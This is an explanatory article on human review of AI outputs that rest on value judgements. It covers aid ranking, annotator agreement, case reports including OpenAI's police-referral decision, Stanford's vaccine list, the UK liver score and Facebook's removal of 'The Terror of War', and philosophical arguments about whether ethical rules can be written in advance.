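# Human review of AI outputs that require ethical judgement

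## What it means to check an output that rests on a value judgement

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a recommendation, a ranking or a draft decision, and can accept, change or reject it. Hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies use it as a safeguard, and in some settings the law requires it. Much of the work is catching mistakes. However, some outputs can be free of mistakes and still be wrong to act on, because acting on them settles a question about what is right, fair or decent. Such outputs are *value-laden*, meaning that whether they are acceptable depends on a value judgement as well as on facts.

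### A ranked list for scarce aid

Suppose a charity can pay 500 cash grants and uses software to rank the 2,000 households that qualify. The income records are correct, the ranking follows the charity's published rule that grants go first where they will do the most good, and the order is legal. The officer who has to approve the list can confirm all of that and still not know whether the household in place 501 should have ranked above the one in place 500. Shrinking budgets make the question more pressing. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a proposal for software that would rank aid recipients, reports that official development assistance fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025.

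A charity that wants to do "the most good" could reasonably put the poorest households first, or those whose lives a grant would improve most, and these can be different households. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied 4,749 households that were eligible for a cash programme in rural Kenya. They used machine learning to predict how much each household would consume without a grant and how much a grant would add. The most deprived half of the sample consumed 45% less per head than the half that stood to gain most, but the effect of a grant on consumption was 64% larger among the likely gainers. Doctors face the same problem when they must choose between the sickest patients and those most likely to recover.

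In the economists' model, a planner wants to maximize the sum of W(Y + Δ) for households that get a grant and W(Y) for those that do not. Y is what a household consumes without a grant, Δ is what the grant adds, and W converts consumption into welfare. The curve of W may flatten as consumption rises, so that an extra dollar counts for more in a poor household. The planner's value judgement is how much more it counts.

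In an invented example, household A lives on $40 a month and a grant would add $10, while household B lives on $80 and the same grant would add $25. If W is the logarithm of consumption, the grant is worth ln(50/40) = 0.22 to A and ln(105/80) = 0.27 to B, so B comes first. If W is −1/Y, which flattens faster, the grant is worth 1/40 − 1/50 = 0.0050 to A and 1/80 − 1/105 = 0.0030 to B, so A comes first. The ranking changes even though the data and forecasts are the same. In the published version of the Kenyan study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting on deprivation alone is unattractive by standard welfare criteria unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". Neither economic analysis nor a survey of Kenyan households can establish how redistributive a planner ought to be.

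The charity might also miss the choice if it tracked only summary statistics, such as the share of recipients who are poor. In *Who Is Prioritized?*, Liu, Ling and Lin (2026) modelled who receives Dibao, China's minimum-income benefit, in a sample of 3,102 households. When they simulated recipient lists with a fixed number of places, different weightings of need and expected gain could select similar shares of low-income households but different individual households.

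### Three jobs for one signature

The charity now asks its officer to sign the list, which raises the question of what the signature is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers who insist on a human rarely say what they want that human to do. They identify nine possible roles, including correcting the system, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing things down and preserving someone's job. When an output rests on a value judgement, the reviewer's most important tasks are finding factual errors, settling the contested question of value, and answering for the decision.

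The most familiar way to check an output is to look for factual errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used software that accused claimants of fraud and began seizing their wages and tax refunds without anyone looking at the cases. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is still very bad but clearly better. Anyone can compare these rates because each claimant either had or had not committed fraud. Similarly, Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to rank rural households and reach the poorest 29%. According to Nowak, it missed 53% of them, a figure that makes sense because the programme already had a defined target group.

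Settling a question of value is different from correcting an error, though the two can look alike. Crootof and colleagues give the case of a medical risk calculator that assumes a blood transfusion will be available if needed. The patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, so the physician adjusts the estimate. The software lacked a fact, and once the physician supplies it, the right adjustment is fairly clear. The charity's officer, however, could know everything about households A and B and would still have to choose between them. Crootof and colleagues treat correcting errors, adjusting for individual circumstances and correcting bias all as matters of accuracy, but they concede that evaluators may differ on what counts as a "right" decision, which is the whole difficulty with the aid list.

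Answering for the decision means that somebody can explain it to household 501 and take the blame if it was indefensible. It is fair to ask this of a person who had the power, information, judgement and time to decide otherwise. Without those, the signatory becomes what the literature calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a related dilemma, in which restricting what an overseer may do can make a system safer but also weakens her responsibility for the outcome. In extreme cases she is merely a scapegoat. A person may therefore be able to do some of the three jobs but not others. For example, an officer may be excellent at spotting wrong incomes and have no mandate to choose between A and B, yet still carry the blame for the choice.

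### Why ordinary quality control does not carry over

A factory inspector compares parts with a specification and counts the defects. The factory can test the inspector by slipping in parts it knows are faulty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, proposes a similar test for automated decisions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests planting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly operators respond. This works well for incomes, because a manager can add a zero to a household's earnings and see whether the officer notices. But the manager cannot plant a wrong ordering of two households without first deciding which ordering is wrong.

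Many ethical questions have no agreed *reference answer*, the answer that people treat as correct when they score an output. Nowak faced this problem when validating a model of how people allocate aid, and remarks that real preference data has "no answer key". Nowak therefore invented a population, fixed its preferences in advance and tested whether the model could recover them. The model passed all sixteen checks. This is good evidence that the fitting procedure works, but the model has not yet learned from any real person's choices, and the same check would be impossible with real data. Nowak also acknowledges that the model's seven criteria for allocating aid reflect a choice about what matters.

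An organisation can create a reference answer by setting a rule. If the charity's board adopts "poorest first, by income per head", it has settled the question of value, at least for the cases it foresaw, and the officer only has to check the list against that rule for errors.

### Who sees what, and when

An officer is unlikely to study all 2,000 files, so software will first run *automated checks*, which need no person and may use a rule, a classifier, a fairness statistic or a second AI model. *Routing* is the procedure that decides which outputs go to a reviewer and which take effect without one, often using a *threshold*, the score at which an action is triggered. Aid agencies can make very different choices about which outputs need a reviewer. Nowak would let the software build a queue for review but never reject anyone. *Deferral* means that a system hands over a case instead of deciding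 it, and *escalation* means that the officer then passes the case to someone with more expertise or authority.

The officer makes an *override* if she departs from the recommended order. She shows *automation bias* if she accepts it without enough scrutiny because the software suggested it. She shows *indecision* if she finds the claims of A and B so evenly balanced that she refuses to choose, which a form with only "approve" and "reject" cannot record. *Nominal review* is formally a review but has little chance of changing the outcome. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers are there mainly to show that somebody has done something. The household has *contestability* if it can challenge the decision and have someone reconsider it.

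A person *in the loop* approves each output before it takes effect, while a person *on the loop* monitors a stream of outputs and steps in when something looks wrong. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) associates monitoring with low-risk systems, on the grounds that it keeps operations efficient and still lets people intervene in critical decisions. Risk is not the only concern with value-laden outputs, because a monitor mostly sees patterns, and the Dibao simulations suggest that two defensible rankings can produce nearly the same pattern while helping different families.

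The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both arrangements, since it defines oversight as any active human involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. These definitions are sensible, but they assume that someone can tell a better decision from a worse one.

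### How far careful reviewers agree

One way to find out whether people can check a value judgement is to give several of them the same cases. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov did this in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) while preparing a test of whether language models treat people differently according to race and gender. They used 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students, and must either report the friend or stay silent. Working independently, three annotators chose an action from the text alone, then chose again after reading the consequences of each option. They also marked which option was better for the person described (here, the bully), regardless of whether it was right.

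On the text alone, two of the annotators made the same choice in 65% of the dilemmas. Because there were only two options, two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two people.

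| Question put to the three annotators | Agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous dilemmas, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should be done? (text alone) | 65–68% | 0.32 | 49 |
| What should be done? (after reading consequences) | 66–69% | 0.36 | 52 |
| Which option is better for the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 | 94 |

The last column follows from the pairwise figures. When three people choose between two options, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does, so on the text alone the figures fit only if 49 of the 100 dilemmas were unanimous. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, which always gives an answer here. The official human decision on the other 51 dilemmas therefore came from a two-to-one vote.

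Three annotators are very few, and they had nothing at stake. A panel of experienced aid workers with a common mandate might well agree more often. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because the same people's agreement on the same dilemmas reached 0.92 when the question was who would benefit. Lack of information does not explain much either, because reading the consequences raised kappa only from 0.32 to 0.36. The dilemmas may still have right answers. One annotator may have been right every time, but there is no independent way to tell from the data which one.

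Shafiei and colleagues needed a reference answer for their test and sensibly asked which action would benefit the person described, because people agreed on that question. It cannot replace the moral question, because in 64 of the dilemmas that person plays a bad role and the right action is not the one that benefits them. For example, almost everyone can see that silence is better for the bully, but that does not make silence right.

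### What "verified" can mean

Verifying something means comparing it with a standard that does not depend on who does the comparing. The officer can verify incomes against payslips and the arithmetic by redoing it, but her own judgement may be the only standard for the order of A and B. If the charity had picked one of the three annotators at random to sign off the 100 dilemmas, the answer in 51 of them would have depended on whom it picked. Whoever signs off such a case has decided the answer rather than verified it.

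The charity can still verify a good deal about how she decided, including whether she had the power to change the order, had time to read the files, and gave reasons. Which of these the law requires is a separate matter. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS checklist includes having more than one independent reviewer, recording how often reviewers agree, and documenting a tie-breaker for when they do not. An agreement rate is practical because it can be calculated without a reference answer, but it is hard to interpret. Two officers may agree because the case is clear, because they have similar backgrounds, or because both followed the software. If they disagree, neither has necessarily made a mistake.

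The tie-breaker uses authority to set the order in which the charity pays, without showing that the order is correct. An honest record of the list would therefore have one entry confirming that an officer has verified the incomes and the arithmetic, and another stating who chose the order and why.

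## Case reports: outputs that no automated check could settle

Several organisations have faced the charity officer's problem in public. In the best-documented cases, the software did roughly what its designers wanted, but people still concluded that somebody should have stopped the output. A better automated check would have helped much more in some cases than in others.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

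On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at the secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The B.C. government (2026) counts another 27 wounded. Eight months earlier OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account and decided not to tell the police.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account. An automated system detected it in June 2025, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police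 about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police.

The software had correctly found the account. The harder question was how likely an attack must be before a company reports a customer to the police. Let B be the good done by a referral that prevents an attack, C the harm done by reporting a harmless person, and p the probability that a referral would prevent an attack. If every referral either prevents an attack or reports a harmless person, referring is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). Someone who thinks a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong referral should refer whenever p is above 1/1,001, which could mean reporting up to 1,000 harmless people for each attack prevented. Someone who puts the ratio at 50 should refer only when p is above about 2%. OpenAI could use records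 of past referrals to help estimate p, but not to decide what the ratio ought to be.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing before the company can treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. Nothing in the account had changed, so the original decision must have depended heavily on the company's criteria. But by then everyone knew about the shooting, and OpenAI could hardly have defended the old criteria.

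OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's review stages. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag accounts, and trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. The reviewers can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that its systems "leave the toughest calls to human judgment", within standards meant "to minimize discretion" (MobileSyrup, 2026). Strict standards prevent a nervous employee from reporting someone who is writing a crime novel, but they can also stop an employee from reporting a danger that the standards don't cover.

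A wrong referral can seriously harm the person referred. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, describes a Brazilian man who spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI alerted the FBI. Prosecutors had not charged him by September, and he denies intending any harm. However, a police official said that officers had confirmed everything the company reported and that the investigation was continuing, so the referral may well have been right. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports his lawyer's complaint that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers. Users can appeal to OpenAI against a ban, but they may not learn of a referral until the police arrive.

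OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no count of arrests or charges. Readers therefore cannot tell from the number whether OpenAI's new criteria are helping it catch more people who are dangerous or mainly leading it to report more who are harmless. OpenAI has promised a fuller safety report in early 2027.

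British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court on 21 September. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that company leaders refused. Its filing claims that "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested these allegations. Survivors had made similar claims in earlier suits, and also alleged that public relations officials had overruled the safety team. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes Kwon's denial that public relations or politics played any part.

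It is hard to know what calling the police would have achieved. Local police already knew of the attacker's instability and had been to the family's home after a fire, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). Another warning might have made them act, or they might have filed it away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting them. The B.C. government (2026) wants national rules with "clear reporting thresholds". Legislators would then set the threshold for reporting, which OpenAI now sets itself.

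### Stanford's first vaccine doses

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine used a scoring formula to choose which employees would receive its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Chen (2020), in *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, reported that the list included seven of roughly 1,300 residents. Residents are doctors in training, and many were treating Covid patients in person. The residents' representatives complained in a letter to the hospital's leaders that the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

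The formula was a set of hand-written rules without machine learning. Guo and Hao (2020), in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors*, explain that employees earned points for age, for the amount of Covid in their job group and department, and for their place in California's vaccine guidelines. Most residents were too young to earn many points for age. They also rotated between departments, and a chief resident told colleagues that they had no fixed location to enter into the calculation. The job points reflected infections among staff rather than contact with infected patients, so employees who caught the virus at a family dinner raised their job group's score as much as those who caught it on a ward.

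An automated test for blank fields would have found the missing locations, and an automated count by job title would have shown that only seven residents were on the list. Someone would still have had to decide whether seven was too few, which is harder to answer if the aim is only to prevent deaths among staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor of 64 who works from home and never sees patients has a 1% chance of infection over the next month and a 1% chance of dying if infected. Her risk of death is 1 in 10,000. A resident of 29 has a 10% chance of infection but only a 0.01% chance of dying if infected, so his risk is 1 in 100,000. On these figures, the doctor should come first if the aim is only to prevent deaths.

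The residents still had a strong case. The hospital was asking them to take a risk that it did not ask of people at home, and it owed them something in return. An infected resident could also pass the virus to patients or leave a ward short of doctors. Given enough data, a planner could add staffing and transmission to the forecast, but counting infections cannot settle the moral question of what the hospital owes to people who take risks on its behalf.

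A Stanford administrator told protesting residents that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the formula for weeks before it went into use. They may have examined the principles carefully without checking whom the formula selected. *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Resident Doctors* (Wamsley, 2020) quotes a letter in which the residents allege that leaders learned of the error on a Tuesday and chose not to revise the plan before releasing it that Thursday. If that is right, the human check failed because leaders did not act on an error they knew about. Stanford apologised on the day of the protest and promised to vaccinate the residents quickly.

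### The score for donor livers in the UK

Stanford could correct its list within days because more vaccine was coming. Donor livers stay scarce, so giving one to a patient means that another goes without. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, began using the Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers from brain-dead donors to adults on the national waiting list. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a score for each suitable patient from 28 facts about the patient and the donor. Patients in a separate, more urgent category come first, and then the patient with the highest score normally gets the offer.

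The score estimates how many days of life the transplant would add over the next five years. It is the area under S₁(t) minus the area under S₀(t) from day 0 to day 1,826, where S₁(t) is the probability that the patient is alive t days after a transplant and S₀(t) is the probability that the same patient is alive t days from now without one.

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia et al., 2024) calculated what this means for patients of different ages. It used records from 1,808 people assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. By the standard measure of severity, the younger patients' liver disease was as bad as that of the older ones.

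| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival within five years, with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Survival within five years, without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's score is nearly twice as high. Survival after a transplant hardly differs between the groups, because the score counts only five years and most people in both groups live through most of them. Almost the whole gap comes from the prediction that younger patients will survive longer without a transplant. Attia and colleagues found that many younger patients would have to become extremely ill before they were likely to be offered a liver, while some older patients could reach the necessary score with disease too mild to qualify for the waiting list.

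Choosing a longer time horizon could reverse the order. In an invented example, a patient of 30 would live another 30 years with a transplant and 2.4 years without one, while a patient of 65 would live 12 years with it and 0.7 without. The younger patient ranks first on lifetime gain, with 27.6 years against 11.3. Over five years, the gains are at most 2.6 years for the younger patient and 4.3 for the older, which puts the older patient first.

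Attia and colleagues acknowledge that after the score was introduced, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates became more equal across age groups. The designers also had a good technical reason for choosing a five-year horizon, since five-year forecasts are more reliable than thirty-year forecasts. Attia and colleagues question the predictions because follow-up was limited and the waiting-list data may contain biases. Statisticians can investigate these concerns by comparing the forecasts with what happened to patients.

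Even perfect forecasts would not settle the dispute about age. One argument for favouring older patients is that they will die sooner without a transplant, while a younger patient may still get a later liver. The argument for favouring younger patients is that they have had less life and stand to lose more of it. Some philosophers and health economists call this the "fair innings" argument: everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life before others receive extra years. Critics reply that a health service should not treat anyone's remaining years as less important because of their age. The designers took a side in this dispute when they stopped the count at five years, although that can look like a purely statistical choice.

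Patients and doctors had already raised concerns when Murgia (2023) described the dispute in a Financial Times report, *Algorithms are deciding who gets organ transplants. Are their decisions fair?* A surgeon can notice that a liver is unsuitable for the patient the computer has named and decline it, but cannot give it to a younger patient instead, and so has no say over who deserves it more. Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, also identified the five-year limit as a central problem. NHS Blood and Transplant was still using the score when this criticism appeared in November 2024.

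### A poll beside a report of a woman's death

In October 2023, Microsoft's news service republished, under licence, a Guardian article reporting that a young woman had died at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software placed a poll beside the article that invited readers to guess why she had died, with murder, accident and suicide as the choices. Hardly anyone defended the poll, whereas people can remain divided over liver allocation after years of argument.

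*Microsoft accused of damaging Guardian's reputation with AI-generated poll* (Milmo, 2023) reported that the poll infuriated readers. At least one blamed and called for the paper to fire the journalist, who had nothing to do with the poll. Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian's parent company, wrote to Microsoft's president that the poll could distress the woman's family and had damaged the reputations of the paper and its reporters. She asked Microsoft not to put experimental AI features beside Guardian journalism without the paper's approval, and to tell readers clearly when it used them.

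The poll might well have passed a routine content check. The question was grammatical and relevant to the article, it contained no insult or false statement, and its three choices covered most of the possibilities. It might have been harmless beside a review of a detective novel, but it was indecent here because a real person had just died, the police were investigating, and her family could see strangers treating her death as a guessing game.

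Microsoft could have prevented this poll with a simple rule against adding polls to reports of deaths. A classifier would probably have recognised the article as such a report, so an automated check had a better chance here than in the other cases. Still, someone first had to think of the rule, and it would also block a poll on whether a city should lower its speed limit after a fatal crash. Software can apply the rule quite easily, but deciding which of the blocked polls would have been acceptable takes more judgement.

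Microsoft said that this poll should never have appeared, switched off automatically generated polls for all news articles, and began an investigation. Turning the feature off was sensible, since newspapers don't need automatically generated polls. It also meant that neither software nor editors had to judge whether a poll was decent.

Any editor who saw the poll would probably have removed it, but an incident two months earlier gives some reason for caution. A Microsoft travel guide to Ottawa had listed the city's food bank, which serves people who cannot afford to eat, among the tourist attractions and suggested visiting on an empty stomach. The company told The Verge that "unsupervised AI" was not to blame and that the article came from algorithmic techniques combined with human review. At least one person had therefore apparently had the chance to catch the mistake.

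### Facebook and "The Terror of War"

In 2016, human reviewers contributed from the start to Facebook's mishandling of a war photograph. The Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted a set of photographs that he thought had changed the history of warfare. One was "The Terror of War", a 1972 picture credited to Nick Ut of the Associated Press, in which a nine-year-old girl, Kim Phúc, runs naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it. When the newspaper Aftenposten covered the story and shared the photograph, Facebook removed that post too, and later one by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg.

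Facebook banned images of naked children, and the girl in the photograph is a naked child, so an accurate nudity detector would have flagged it and a reviewer who applied the rule consistently would have removed it. The reviewers who did remove it were following their instructions. Cooke, Levine and Volz (2016) report in *Facebook executives feel the heat of content controversies* that, according to former employees, trainers had already used this photograph as an example of an image to remove despite its historical importance, because it shows a naked child in distress who had not consented to the photograph.

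Espen Egil Hansen, Aftenposten's editor-in-chief, published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on the newspaper's front page. He accused Facebook of failing to distinguish child pornography from a famous war photograph, and of using its power over what people see without an editor's sense of responsibility. Kim Phúc, by then an adult, also supported showing the picture. Her view matters because trainers had given the lack of consent as one reason for removing it.

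Facebook first replied that it is difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one case and not in others. This argument deserves more sympathy than it received. Reviewers had to check many images quickly, often without knowing where a picture came from. An exception for important photographs would require them to decide what counts as important, and people who share abusive images would have an incentive to claim that theirs qualify. A company might reasonably accept the loss of some valuable pictures to protect children better. But the argument is weak in this case because it concerns photographs that reviewers don't recognize, and everyone involved knew what this one was.

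Facebook reinstated the photo within a day of the front page. *Facebook backs down from 'napalm girl' censorship and reinstates photo* (Levin, Wong and Harding, 2016) quotes the company's explanation that the picture was an "iconic image of historical importance" and that the value of sharing it outweighed the value of removal. The company also promised to adjust its review tools so that people could post it. Once someone has decided that a particular photograph may stay, software can easily recognise copies and leave them alone, but that decision does not settle whether a new photograph from another war should stay.

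In October 2016 Facebook announced that it would begin to allow more material that was newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if it broke its rules. Its parent company, Meta, reported 68 such exceptions in the year to June 2022. This is a tiny number for a company whose users post billions of items, though one exception can cover many copies. The figure doesn't show whether very few banned posts deserve an exception or whether most of those that do never reach anyone with the authority to grant one.

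### Cases that nobody reports

These disputes became public because someone could see the output and get other people to listen. Hansen had a front page and the support of a prime minister. The Guardian had a commercial relationship with Microsoft, and Stanford's residents were numerous and worked in the same place. Patients waiting for a liver were in a much weaker position because most of them could see only that no offer had come. It took researchers with access to the formula to show how strongly the score depended on age. A person who is denied a loan or a job interview because of a value judgement built into a ranking may never find out that anyone made that judgement.

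Collections of incidents also have this problem. The AI Incident Database, which reprints TechCrunch's article on Tumbler Ridge, gathers reports that people have published or submitted. It is a good place to find examples, but the number of entries could rise because AI systems are causing more harm, because more people are using them, or because journalists have become more interested. To estimate how often value-laden outputs go wrong, we would need to know how many there were, including those that nobody complained about. We would also need some agreement on which of them were wrong, and there is no such agreement in the liver dispute.

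Successful reviews are even harder to count. If an editor had deleted the Sydney poll before publication, Milmo would have had nothing to report. When OpenAI's reviewers correctly dismiss an account as harmless, its owner may never know it was reviewed. The company's October announcement gave the number of referrals for one quarter, but not how many accounts its reviewers had considered and decided not to refer, or what their owners did next.

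## Arguments over whether ethical checks can be written in advance

After their mistakes, Microsoft and Facebook could each have written a better rule. Adding such rules might gradually reduce the need for human reviewers, but some philosophers and legal theorists think automated checks can never cover every case. Researchers have also proved that several reasonable demands for fairness contradict one another. Some of these arguments support having a person review each case, while others show only that somebody must choose a rule and defend it.

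### What a kind person knows

A kind person tries not to hurt others, but sometimes she has to upset someone because another person has a right that matters more. A manager who spares a colleague's feelings by giving him the credit for someone else's work is not being kind in an admirable way. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) used this sort of conflict to argue that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair, since she has to recognise when another person's rights matter more than someone's feelings. He concluded that kindness, fairness and the other virtues are parts of a single ability to see what a situation requires.

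McDowell, following Aristotle, thought that what a virtuous person knows could not be written down as a set of principles from which to deduce the right answer in each case. However carefully someone drafted the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically "would strike one as wrong". This could happen without the drafter having changed their mind, because their outlook never amounted to a formula.

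It may be impossible to produce a ranking of ethical concerns in advance, though one would help. McDowell describes a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She does this out of concern for her friends, but on another evening she might rightly leave the same friend alone because her child is ill. To get both evenings right from a rulebook, she would need to have ranked friends, children and parties for every kind of situation before knowing which situations she would face. McDowell thinks the person instead sees one fact as the most important, or *salient*, on each occasion. An automated check that looks for a fixed list of facts will miss the decisive one if it is not on the list.

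When two reviewers disagree and one can only say "you simply aren't seeing it", we may suspect that both are following hunches rather than reasoning. McDowell replies that even in arithmetic, people agree because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and he thinks it unreasonable to dismiss moral judgement for depending on such a sense too. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1,000 and then 1,004, 1,008, sincerely believing that he is going on as before. His earlier answers did not rule this out, and repeating the instruction may not help, because he already thinks he is following it.

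The example defends judgement well, but it is a weaker argument against written rules. Arithmetic has a rule, and a calculator will follow it past 1,000. McDowell's claim that morality has no such rule rests mostly on the experience that exceptions keep appearing, however subtle the code. This is decent evidence, but not proof. His claim also concerns principles that somebody can state, whereas many AI systems learn from examples, as McDowell's own moral learners do. Only testing can show whether these systems handle new cases as a thoughtful person would.

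### Features that change sides

A simple content filter might add up points for features such as nudity or a child in the picture. This assumes that each feature always pushes the verdict in the same direction. Dancy (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, rejects that assumption. He holds that a feature that makes one action better can make another worse and be irrelevant to a third, a view called the *holism of reasons*. An act's illegality can count in its favour if the point is to protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow as he works is considerate, but that doesn't make the act better. The girl's nakedness in "The Terror of War" was Facebook's reason for removing the photograph and also a large part of what the photograph showed about napalm.

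A points system easily handles cases where a large consideration outweighs a small one, as when a medical emergency outweighs a lunch appointment. It goes wrong when a feature it counts for an action should count against it, or vice versa. Dancy gives the example of a person who has promised not to keep her next three promises. When she makes the next one, it is hard to say whether she has a reason to keep it or to break it.

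*Generalists*, who think that morality rests on principles, can reply by making the principle longer. A promise gives you a reason to act unless you promised something immoral, or somebody forced you to promise, and so on. Dancy objects that these additions are not themselves reasons. The absence of a threat only allows the promise to count; it is not why you should keep your word. This distinction is fair in philosophy, but it doesn't matter for an automated check, since a program gives the same answer whether a line of code records a reason or a condition on a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes a general version of this reply to Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. On this version, whether a feature counts for or against an act may vary in regular ways, and then someone can write the regularities down.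 Dancy's examples therefore rule out simple points systems, but not longer rules.

The length of the rules would depend on how many exceptions matter. A check with 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If any combination might reverse the verdict, nobody could consider them all, but if only a few exceptions matter, one page might be enough. McKeever and Ridge argue that there must be a good deal of order in how features affect verdicts, because otherwise nobody could reliably judge new cases. Some of their critics reply that even wise people can fail in utterly new circumstances. If so, neither a rulebook nor a wise person is fully reliable in those circumstances.

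Other philosophers keep the rules short and leave the exceptions open. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. For Mark Lance and Margaret Little, lying is wrong in normal conditions, which exclude games whose players enjoy deceiving one another. Such principles may well be true, and people can use them, but they are less useful to a programmer, whose software would have to establish that no other principle overrides the rule or that conditions are normal.

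### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long faced the same problem. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or electric toy cars. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) called this uncertainty about borderline cases the *open texture* of rules.

Better drafting cannot remove this uncertainty about how a rule applies, partly because nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. Hart also argues that people do not have settled aims about cases they have never imagined. Someone who bans vehicles from a park has preferred quiet to cars, but has not chosen between quiet and the pleasure that children get from toy cars. Whoever rules on the first toy car is making a new choice. An organisation can avoid such choices by fixing a definition and applying it whatever happens.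 Its decisions will be predictable, but it will have settled future questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

Lon Fuller thought it could be unclear whether a rule should apply even when its wording plainly covered the case. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied to a lecture in which Hart had used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Fuller asked about a working military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it was not plain to Fuller that the rule ought to exclude it. A well-designed classifier might report low confidence about the toy car and pass it to a person, but it would report high confidence about the truck. Facebook's photograph was like the truck, since nobody doubted that it showed a naked child.

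Hart still thought that people can apply most legal rules for themselves, and that some subjects suit rules better than others. A ban on killing works because few circumstances make killing acceptable and lawmakers can list them. But no legislature can specify in advance what taking reasonable care requires in every situation. Drivers should normally stop and look, but perhaps not when they are carrying a man who is bleeding to death. In such areas the law sets a general standard and leaves a regulator or a court to decide what it requires. Rules can also have exceptions. Hart wrote, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." For example, you may break a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill, but you should ordinarily keep your promises.

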